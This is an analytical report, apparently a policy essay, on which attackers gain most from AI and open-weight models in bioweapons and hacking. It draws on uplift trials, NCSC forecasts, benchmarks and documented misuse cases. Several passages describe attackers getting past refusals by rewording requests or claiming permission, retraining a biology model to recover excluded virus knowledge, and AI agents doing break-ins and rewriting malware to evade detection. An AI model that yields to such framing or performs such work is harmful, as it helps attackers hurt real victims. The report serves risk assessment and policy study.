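Aum is a good example of a moderately resourced attacker with many complementary skills and a few serious gaps. Sandbrink gives similar examples from al-Qaeda, whose lead scientist on biological weapons specialised in food production, and from Iraq's state programme. Each group had a trained scientist but needed knowledge from a neighbouring field. These cases fit premise 4 better than premise 3, but three historical failures can't show how many novices would have succeeded with the same help.

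### Chatbots and biological design tools

The evidence so far has been about chatbots, but biologists also use AI models trained on the sequences of proteins, genes or whole genomes. Sandbrink called these biological design tools and argued that their risk differs from that of chatbots, which mainly make existing knowledge available to more people. Design tools could raise the limit on what skilled people can do, perhaps letting them create pathogens worse than any found in nature.

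If this distinction holds, who gains most depends on the kind of model. A novice has little use for a tool that proposes a new protein, because someone still has to decide what to ask for, make the protein and test it. A well-equipped laboratory can do all of that and use the results to improve the next design.

States might also gain more from design tools than premise 2 suggests. Sandbrink points out that the United States left its 1960s bioweapons out of its war plans, partly because they could harm its own troops. If design tools made such weapons more predictable or easier to aim at a particular population, states might find them more attractive. AI would then give states a new capability as well as lowering the cost of what they could already do.

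Design tools have advanced considerably since Sandbrink wrote. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used the models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of them worked in laboratory tests. No published study has yet used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed that it works. Such a pathogen would need many properties at once, such as the ability to spread between people and escape the immune system, and a new sequence doesn't guarantee any of them.

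The boundary between chatbots and specialist design tools has also become less clear. In one of Anthropic's tests, models predicted how well certain genetic sequences would work and then designed better ones. Mythos 5, a general-purpose model, did better than 90% of 57 skilled participants at prediction and better than at least three-quarters of them at design. Sandbrink had expected chatbots to make design tools easier to use, or eventually to replace them. This could let people who can't run a specialist tool produce advanced designs, but a novice would still have trouble telling a good design from a bad one without testing it.

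### What open weights add in biology

None of the trials compared an open model with a closed one. Active Site and Anthropic gave people closed models with safeguards switched off, so their results show how much AI helps people when it doesn't refuse requests, not the added effect of releasing a model openly.

The safeguards on closed models seem to have been easy to get past in mid-2025. Nearly 90% of the novices who used AI in Scale AI's study gave no indication of trouble with the safeguards. These novices could already get help from closed models, so an open model would have added little for them.

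Some developers have since made their biology safeguards much stronger. AISI compared two leading closed models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours for the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. However, AISI could still break the safeguards of every system it tested, and their strength varied widely between companies.

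As in the earlier calculation, stronger safeguards could make open release more valuable to a novice than to a trained team that can get past them. But if Active Site's results still hold, the novice could do little with an open model in a laboratory. A trained biologist who can't get past safeguards could gain the most from open release, because they can use the help and can't get it elsewhere.

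Open design tools are already common. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. A new release may therefore add little unless it does something no existing tool can.

Developers have tried to make open design tools safer by leaving dangerous data out of training. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers then retrained the model on data from 110 such viruses and recovered a modest part of the missing ability. Such retraining takes biological data and machine-learning skill, which novices usually lack.

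### What nobody has measured

The Economist reported in May 2026 that the field had no good data on whether AI helps experts or novices more. It described some researchers, including Cassidy Nelson, director of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, as particularly concerned about people with some expertise. Active Site's trial tested only people with almost no expertise. Anthropic's tests of people with PhDs ended with a written plan, so they can't show whether a trained biologist would notice errors left in the plan once work began.

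A laboratory trial could address this directly by comparing people with and without AI in each of three groups: novices, biology graduates and specialists. It would have to be large, because Active Site's 153 participants were too few to measure a modest effect in just one group. Specialists are also harder and more expensive to recruit than undergraduates.

Published experiments have used harmless stand-ins, and real pathogens may need different handling. No study has examined whether AI could help someone keep production going long enough to make a weapon at scale. Researchers may be unable to test some questions openly because, according to The Economist, building the components of a biological weapon to show that AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

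Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told The Economist that the team was especially interested in people who are very good at using AI, and that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences. Those wrong sequences held back many novices in the first trial. If newer models produce fewer of them, novices could gain more than they did in 2025 without learning any more biology.

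## Which hackers do forecasts and tests expect to gain?

Unlike a biological attack, which requires someone to work in a laboratory, a cyberattack takes place mostly on computers, where a model can do much of the work itself. Forecasts and trials of hacking tend to show novices improving more than moderately resourced attackers, which counts against premise 3. But these forecasts and trials mainly cover the technical part of an attack, and an attacker also has to pick a victim, avoid getting caught and profit from the break-in.

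### The 2024 forecast

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, rates how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the following two years. The top group is highly capable states. The middle group combines other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised crime groups, so it closely matches a moderately resourced attacker. The third group is novices with limited resources, including opportunistic criminals and hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause).

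| Stage of the attack | Highly capable states | Middle group | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering (tricking people), phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) |
| Tools (malware and exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from low base) |
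| Lateral movement (spreading through a network) | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration (taking data out) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The scale runs from minimal to moderate, then unqualified "uplift", then significant. The middle group does not gain more than both of the others in any row. Novices gain most in reconnaissance and social engineering, and all three groups gain equally in exfiltration. In lateral movement, the middle group gains more than novices but only as much as states.

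In the row for tools, the middle group gains least, the opposite of an inverted U. The entry for states in that row gives a likelihood, so it is hard to compare with the others. The NCSC thought AI could write malware that evades security filters only if it was trained on good examples, and that highly capable states might have enough malware to train it.

The ratings are rough, and this row doesn't quite fit the NCSC's accompanying text. The NCSC wrote that any limited help with malware and exploits would very probably go only to attackers who were already capable, yet in the table it rated the help with tools as greater for novices than for organised crime groups.

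The phrase "from low base" also matters because the NCSC did not say whether its scale measures improvement in absolute terms or relative to each group's starting point. Suppose AI raises the number of people fooled per 1,000 phishing emails from one to five for a novice, and from 20 to 30 for a gang. The novice's success rate rises fivefold and the gang's by only half, but the gang gains ten victims per 1,000 emails and the novice four. If the NCSC was rating relative improvement, its table is compatible with an inverted U in the number of additional victims.

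A forecast that states the starting point would avoid this problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a way to make one. The researchers divide an attack into steps and estimate the risk with little or no AI. They then use a model's scores on hacking tests and the judgement of a panel of experts to estimate how AI changes each step.

The NCSC was also rating AI in general, so the table does not show what open weights add. A criminal can get a fluent phishing email from an ordinary chatbot, for example. The table covers the two years to January 2026, and the NCSC assumed no major breakthrough in AI during that time. It therefore records what analysts with access to classified intelligence expected, and is no longer a guide to current models.

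The ratings also cover each group separately, although the NCSC thought it almost certain that capable criminal groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay. Novices would then get part of their gain from the middle group, which would earn money that the rating of its own hacking ability doesn't include.

### What the NCSC expected by 2027

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment describes a similar division of labour, though it has no comparable table. Skilled criminals would find ways round the safeguards on commercial models and sell the results as a service. Novices would then get better at opportunistic information gathering and disruption, again "from a low base".

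The NCSC expected the most important change to be in finding and exploiting software flaws, with different attackers benefiting from different kinds of flaw. Skilled groups would get better at finding zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet. For flaws that already have a fix, AI tools would increase attacks on anyone slow to install it. The time between a flaw's announcement and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days.

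The second of these expectations has held up fairly well. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC now thinks attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. That should help less skilled attackers, because somebody else has already found the flaws.

The expectation that advanced attacks would need skilled people until 2027 has held up less well, because two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports 23 successful runs across the two models. Successful runs with GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol, from an earlier generation, never succeeded.

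Zero Energy is a simulation, so the result doesn't strictly refute a forecast about real attacks. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC reacted by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The NCSC warned that any analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and its own forecasts are that old.

The NCSC's newer predictions leave open which attackers will gain most. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC considers it highly likely that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The NCSC also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their operations by then. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) predicts greater speed, scale and efficiency, which are most useful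 to people who can already carry out an attack.

### Hackers with and without AI

RAND's study for AISI is the main randomised trial of hackers at different skill levels. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up a complete attack. Some were novices and others were technical users, a few of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

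On the easiest chain, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' by 5. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants who did were 1.4 times as fast. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

These results suggest that novices gained more, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. If the trial had about 40 people in each of four groups, for instance, a 13-point difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. The speed comparison also leaves out everyone who got stuck.

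AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" and thinks AI gave beginners some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. AI did not seem to make every later step easier. Such help could lead more people to attempt attacks, even if few get far.

The trial also covered only part of the range of skill, because RAND set out to study people below expert level. No participant resembled a leading state's hackers, and the technical participants may have been less capable than a professional criminal group. As with the harder attack in the logistic example, the people who would gain most on the difficult chains may have been more skilled than anyone in the trial.

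Half of the participants with AI had a request refused at least once. Of those, 40%, or about a fifth of everyone using AI, needed three or more follow-ups. An open model without refusals would have saved them some effort. But RAND describes the refusals as making people less efficient, and many seem to have got help eventually, so the advantage might have been small for tasks like these.

A capture-the-flag contest run by the security training company Hack The Box produced a pattern closer to an inverted U. In such contests, players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden pieces of text. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 1,078 teams had three days to attempt 36 challenges. AI agents (models that can run commands and act on the results) were used by 120 teams, and the other 958 worked without them.

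Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* reports that teams with AI had their largest advantage on medium-difficulty challenges, which they solved at 3.89 times the rate of human-only teams. On hard challenges, the advantage fell to 2.97 times. The company concludes that mid-level staff benefit most, since many of them spend their time on work of medium difficulty. But these figures compare tasks of different difficulty rather than people of different skill, and beginners and experts can also attempt medium-difficulty challenges.

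The results by skill depend on what one measures:

- **Challenges solved:** The advantage of having AI was 3.2 times overall but only 1.7 times among the top 5% of teams. Lower-ranked teams solved many more challenges with AI.
- **Speed:** Elite teams with AI worked three to four times as fast on each challenge. Lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

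The contest had only 36 challenges, which limits how much the best teams could gain. A team able to solve 20 without AI can solve at most 1.8 times as many with it, however good its agent is. Teams also chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have been more skilled or more committed to begin with. Hack The Box's results therefore can't show how much of the difference AI caused.

The weaker teams' trouble with loops resembles that of the beginners in the 24-hour university contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. There is less evidence about complete beginners. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent system on challenges from a national competition. The student tried many strategies and spent little time on each. This case shows how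 a beginner might get started, but not how much the AI helped.

### When the model does the hacking

In RAND's trial, people used AI as a chatbot, so they had to understand its advice, carry it out and notice when it was wrong. An agent can run the commands itself, read the error messages and try something else, so the user has much less to do.

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND gave the trial's challenges to an agent, Claude Code. Human participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder ones. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person had to step in only occasionally, mainly when a program stopped responding.

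On tasks like these, a novice and a technical user can now expect much the same result, so the novice, who started lower, gains more. The same thing happens in the logistic example when help becomes very large, and premise 3 therefore no longer holds for this kind of task. The novice didn't need open weights, since Claude Code runs on closed models that were publicly available. The remaining barrier was installing the software, and a chatbot can help with that.

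How far this extends depends on the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can finish alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long each test task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which means almost a sixfold increase each year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt, so AISI no longer had tasks long enough to measure its limit.

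Other measurements also show AI hacking capabilities growing. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety company that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. In its first trends report, the UK AI Security Institute found that models succeeded on 50% of apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete a task typically requiring more than ten years of experience.

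Money can also replace some of the user's skill. When AISI let models process 100 million tokens during a simulated attack instead of 10 million, their performance improved by up to 59%. This required a larger budget but no particular technical skill from the operator. That favours the middle group over novices, but only slightly while a single attempt costs so little. Even the $168 median for Zero Energy is well within the lowest financial tier of Zhang's scheme.

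Attackers don't necessarily need the best model. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, in tests by the security company XBOW, cheaper models had become good enough for practical use by August 2026. Six months earlier, mid-tier models had struggled with moderately complex tasks and tended to get lost during long ones. By August, they could finish most of these tasks and were cheap enough to run repeatedly. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that with this extra time they could sometimes overtake a frontier model.

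Low prices and openness overlap here but are different. GLM-5.2 has open weights, while the other models Johnson lists, such as Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are closed. An attacker who can use a closed model gets much of the same benefit. For the most advanced attacks, open models are still some months behind, and the NCSC expects them to reach the level shown on Zero Energy during 2027, according to KBY Technologies.

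Agents could also help leading states. If Sulmeyer is right that a shortage of experts limits the number of sophisticated operations, agents would let a state run more of them. The middle group could therefore gain less from agents than either novices or states, as in the NCSC's row for tools.

### Which skills still separate attackers?

The tests leave out several things that a real attacker has to do:

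- **Choosing a target:** In contests and simulations, the organisers choose the target and decide what counts as success. A criminal has to work out which organisations are vulnerable, have something valuable and might pay.
- **Staying hidden:** Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders. AISI's results there don't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network, and the NCSC thinks that attacks of this kind would probably be detectable.
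- **Turning access into money:** A simulated attack ends when the model reaches its goal. A real thief still has to sell the data or extort the victim, then collect the payment without revealing who they are.

AI can help with some of this. In 2024 the NCSC forecast that it would speed up reconnaissance and pick out the most valuable files from stolen data. But nobody has measured how much AI helps people of different skill levels run a whole criminal operation, and a realistic experiment would have to involve real victims. Sperisen and colleagues recommend at least testing agents against active defenders, though this is more expensive and the result depends on how good the defenders are.

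To see why these other skills matter, suppose an attack succeeds only if both the technical work and everything else go well, and that the two are independent. Suppose also that an agent gives anyone who uses it an 80% chance of success at the technical work but doesn't help with the rest. The state keeps using its own people because they are more reliable than the agent.

| Attacker (illustrative numbers) | Technical work without AI | Everything else | Success without AI | Success with agent | Gain |
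|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 8% | 7.5 points |
| Middle group | 50% | 60% | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| Leading state | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 0 points |

The agent makes the novice exactly as good as the middle group at the technical work, yet the middle group gains more than twice as many percentage points. The novice gains more in relative terms, with a chance of success that rises sixteenfold, compared with 60% for the middle group. The NCSC's finding about novices and the Goldilocks argument could therefore both be correct about the same attack.

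The middle group gains the most in this example only if novices can't get the other skills. Criminal markets already sell some of those skills as services. If novices could hire people who do everything else as well as the middle group does, the agent would raise their chance of success from 3% to 48%, a gain of 45 percentage points, compared with 18 for the middle group.

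## Which attackers have been seen to gain?

Real attacks include the steps that tests leave out, but nobody can observe the same attack both with and without AI. In the published cases from 2025 and 2026, attackers at every skill level got useful work out of AI. The cases don't make clear who gained most, and it is even less clear what open weights added.

### The cases side by side

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed accounts, covering misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looks back at a campaign Anthropic disrupted in 2025. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little skill. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) covers a September report by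 Google.

The other two cases involve Artex, a free program that directs a language model through the stages of a break-in. They come from Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints an FBI alert, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The table lists attackers roughly from least to most capable.

| Attacker | Skill and resources before AI | What the AI did | Model | Reported result | Source |
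|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in Addis Ababa | Little skill, working alone | Most of the technical work | Closed (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2) | Hacked at least 14 companies | Uren |
| Attacker of South Korean banks | Unknown | Ran break-ins through Artex | Open and closed | Took data on about 67,000 people | Hays Post |
| Suspected criminal in Google's report | Unclear | Ran a mass theft of login details | A coding chatbot | Took thousands of logins in under six hours | SiliconANGLE |
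| French-speaking hacktivist | Able programmer, working alone | Wrote tools, looked for weaknesses, organised data | Closed (Claude) | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic |
| Group including two Chinese undergraduates | Small trained team | Searched for unknown flaws and wrote exploits | Closed (Claude) | Targeted about 50 organisations and took data from several | Anthropic |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Experienced criminals | Explored victims' systems and extracted data | Closed (Claude) | Reached about 200 organisations through one supplier | Anthropic |
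| Russian-aligned spies | Leading state | Rebuilt malware, ran phishing, sorted stolen data | Closed (Claude) | Targeted more than 20 organisations | Anthropic |
| Chinese state-backed group, 2025 | Leading state | Carried out most stages itself | Closed (Claude Code) | Broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries | Guru and colleagues |
| Vapor Panda, a China-linked group | Leading state | Ran break-ins through Artex | Includes DeepSeek (open) | Targeted more than 200 organisations | Bot Mutiny |

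Six of the nine attackers used only closed models, as far as the accounts show. Five of those six cases come from Anthropic, which can see only what people do with Claude, so the table can't be used to estimate how often attackers choose open models.

### A hacker with little skill

The man in Addis Ababa is the best-documented case of a near-novice succeeding. OALABS, a security research group, obtained a copy of the files he kept on a hacked server, including records of his work with the models. According to Uren, he often gave Claude only a vague request, and Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. OALABS concluded that the model supplied much of the technical skill he seemed to lack.

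This is evidence against premise 3, at least for the technical part of an attack. The attacker still lacked other skills. He edited his CV on the hacked server, which revealed his full name, location and LinkedIn profile. Uren mentions stolen data but no money, so the attacker may have made little from the 14 break-ins.

He also didn't need open weights. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time he toned down the wording, insisted that he had permission to do the work, and got what he wanted. Uren thinks he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a local machine. An open model would have added almost nothing for him at the time, but it could matter to someone like him once closed models refuse more.

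One man's case doesn't show how many other beginners tried and failed. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, found wide differences in sophistication within every category of use it identified. Google reports that the criminal market in AI tools matured in 2025 and lowered the barrier for poorly resourced attackers. That could mean many more successes or just more attempts.

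### Students and professional criminals

CyberScoop attributes one of Anthropic's cases to two Chinese undergraduates, but Anthropic describes a larger group, and at least one of the students was not a novice. Both were studying computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking.

The group had Claude search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product by testing them in its own lab. Most beginners would not have had a lab or known what to test. These attackers had the right skills but not enough time or specialists, which is close to what premise 4 describes.

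The ShinyHunters affiliates had even more of the complementary skills. The collective was already known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to publish it. In one attack, affiliates broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

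Anthropic notes that the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from, and left the details to the AI. In this they resembled the man in Addis Ababa, but they could also resell access, extort victims and sell stolen card details through an online shop. The same technical help was probably worth far more to them because they already had a business that could use it.

SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that Google reached a similar conclusion the same month: AI lets attackers work at a scale more typical of larger groups, such as those affiliated with states. The article's main example is the six-hour theft of login details, which it attributes to TeamPCP, a group that had written its own malware and attacked widely used software libraries. SiliconANGLE mentions only a suspected financially motivated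 attacker. If TeamPCP was responsible, this is another gain for an established group. Otherwise the attacker's earlier skill is unknown, so the case can't help us compare groups.

### State hackers save time and money

Anthropic links its Russian case to Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with Russian state espionage. The hackers targeted Ukrainian officials, European governments and makers of military drones. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency.

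Their AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect their malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected again. Normally, attackers have to spend time and money replacing tools that are detected. A group this skilled could already replace its tools, so AI mainly made the work faster and cheaper. A measure of whether attacks succeed would barely reflect this gain.

Anthropic concludes that AI has "leveled the playing field" between small criminal groups and states, and that they now differ more in intent than in sophistication. Its report describes a lone hacktivist, a criminal crew and a state team using similar methods, but this doesn't show that they gained equally. Anthropic defines uplift partly by how much more harm an attacker does with AI than without it, yet the report doesn't estimate what each attacker would have done without AI. Anthropic also found that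 people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money.

### What 832 banned accounts show

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, a larger sample that might reveal a pattern individual cases can't. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage.

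The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers saw more people of low and moderate skill using Claude both to prepare for break-ins and during them. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. But only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to spread through a network, the stage where the NCSC predicted in 2024 that AI would help least.

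An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. Guru and colleagues infer that the people who get the most out of AI aren't necessarily the most skilled.

That doesn't show whether the gain peaks in the middle. A correlation measures how closely the data follow a straight line, and a symmetrical inverted U would have a correlation of zero. Average scores for each skill level would be more informative, but they would still measure how worrying each account was rather than how much AI had added. A skilled hacker can score highly for an attack that would have succeeded without AI.

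### Where open models appear

Artex provides most of the recent evidence about open models. Its code is public, but it is not a model, so users have to connect one. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states use it. The FBI thinks it lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. The alert describes what Artex makes possible but doesn't break down its users by skill.

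Investigators most often found DeepSeek's Flash models in the attackers' copies of Artex that they could examine. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and apparent lack of safeguards when users present an attack as security testing. This fits the earlier point that a cheap, permissive model can be more useful to attackers than the strongest one.

However, Artex sends its requests to outside model providers, so an attacker who picks DeepSeek may be paying for DeepSeek's own hosted service. In that case, the attacker would benefit from the same weak safeguards and low price even if DeepSeek had kept its weights private. Open weights would add only the option of moving to another host.

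The South Korean bank attacks show that an attacker may depend little on any one model. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) names Claude Code, DeepSeek, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a mix of open and closed models, in connection with the attacks. *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the culprit may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong. But *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link, so the attacker's skill remains unknown. Vapor Panda also used more than one model, according to *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (CrowdStrike, 2026).

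The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers combine programs like Artex with either cheap open models or access from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers can use resold access to a closed model instead of an open one, so what openness adds depends partly on how cheap and reliable the resellers are.

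Skilled attackers can also steal access themselves. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, the codes that let software use a customer's paid AI account. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. According to Greig, Amazon found China-linked groups using stolen keys to run AI that searched for more keys.

All this counts against premise 4, because these moderately resourced attackers had a good substitute for open weights. A novice who can't steal keys would have to buy them and might get cheated. For example, Anthropic describes a reseller that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' login details.

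Another of Anthropic's cases supports premise 4 and is the clearest known example of a moderately resourced attacker who wanted a frontier model and could not get it. A Russian-speaking criminal, who had demanded at least $1.5 million for data stolen from one victim, wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. A campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all failed. If Anthropic had published the weights, he could have downloaded them.

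Artex also shows that a developer can do little after release. The original developer removed the code in October, saying that people had abused it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 Artex control pages exposed to the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

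### Black October

In late October 2026, people began using the name "Black October" for a burst of serious flaws disclosed in widely used software, including PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a platform where companies store their code. According to Lambert, those who used the name saw the disclosures as the moment when the hacking risks of AI began to materialise.

A disclosed flaw does harm only when someone uses it on a victim who hasn't installed the fix. If a defender finds the flaw first, disclosure may prevent harm, although companies still have to pay for the repairs. Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit probably developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

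Martin (2026) wrote in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Britain's NCSC said that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than 1,000 security fixes in a month. Martin wrote that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

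Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements may be consistent, because AI-assisted attacks can replace ordinary ones and victims often report incidents late. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new, so the attacks it had seen came from faster use of familiar weaknesses, not from the discoveries of Black October.

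The difference also affects who gains. The Record quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, as saying that AI makes large-scale exploitation more likely in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". Old weaknesses are easier for attackers to exploit.

These events led Lambert to reconsider his earlier view that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released openly. He had been responding to warnings such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert treated such warnings as predictions that events could prove wrong.

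In his reassessment, he conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. He gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability. But he still saw a large difference between technology companies working harder to protect their users and public infrastructure going down.

The evidence since then supports that distinction, but it also gives Lambert more reason to be nervous. Attacks have increased, but AI has not caused infrastructure to break down. In mid-November, a series of failures hit Microsoft 365, American air travel and several large banks just as the FBI issued its alert. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence had emerged linking the outages to Artex. But Lambert's argument is about total harm, so it could be right whichever attackers gain most.

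### Why the published cases are a skewed sample

Closed providers can study their own users in detail but can't see what those users do after switching to another model. Private use of open weights leaves even fewer traces. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS searched the internet for computers running Ollama, a program for hosting open models, and noted that these machines run without a provider's monitoring or abuse controls.

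Investigators often learn about such use only because an attacker makes a mistake. CrowdStrike could read the conversations between Vapor Panda's agents because the group's control server intermittently exposed them. The man in Addis Ababa left his CV next to his attack records. Careful attackers make fewer mistakes, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented in the cases that outside investigators find.

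Publication can bias the sample in the other direction. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found, a selection that favours ambitious attacks over routine fraud. Guru and colleagues likewise chose accounts with enough detail to classify. Security firms and AI developers also have commercial reasons to publish, since a report can advertise their products or show that their safeguards work.

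These biases could create an inverted U by themselves. Here is how many cases a closed provider might publish under invented assumptions:

| Attackers (illustrative numbers) | Number using AI | Use the provider's model | Provider catches | Provider publishes | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 80% | 50% of those | 1% of those caught | 4 |
| Middle groups | 200 | 50% | 30% of those | 20% of those caught | 6 |
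| State teams | 50 | 40% | 20% of those | 50% of those caught | 2 |

The middle groups have the most published cases even though there are five times as many novices. The calculation doesn't depend on how much AI helped anyone, so counting real incidents can't show which group gains the most.

### A peak in the middle, or a general levelling up?

The cases fit a general rise in attackers' technical ability better than a clear peak among moderately resourced attackers. A man with little skill hacked 14 companies, and a lone programmer did work that once took a team. The NCSC, the FBI, Google and Anthropic all describe attackers working faster and at greater scale. Their agreement is not fully independent, because they draw on some of the same incidents and on one another's research, but they also have different views of the problem.

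Moderately resourced attackers seem best placed to do harm with this ability. The ShinyHunters affiliates took over a terabyte from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, and had ways to profit from it. But the collective was already stealing data on a large scale before it used AI, so the size of its thefts overstates how much it gained from AI. The man in Addis Ababa may have gone from almost no successful attacks to 14, which could be a larger improvement in ability than the collective's.

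There is too little evidence to say which group of attackers gained most from AI, and even less about the effect of open release. Most of the attackers described in detail got what they needed from closed models, and attackers using open models were the hardest to observe. To compare the gains, investigators would need to report what each attacker had achieved before using AI, whether the model ran privately or through a hosting service, and which requests closed models had refused.

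## Does the pattern hold for terrorism, propaganda and nuclear weapons?

A model helps an attacker most when it supplies the only thing they lack. Besides what a model could supply, novices in biology lacked laboratory skill, and novices in hacking often had no way to profit from a break-in. The main obstacle is different for terrorism, propaganda and nuclear weapons, so the level of resources at which a model helps most may differ too.

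### Armed groups

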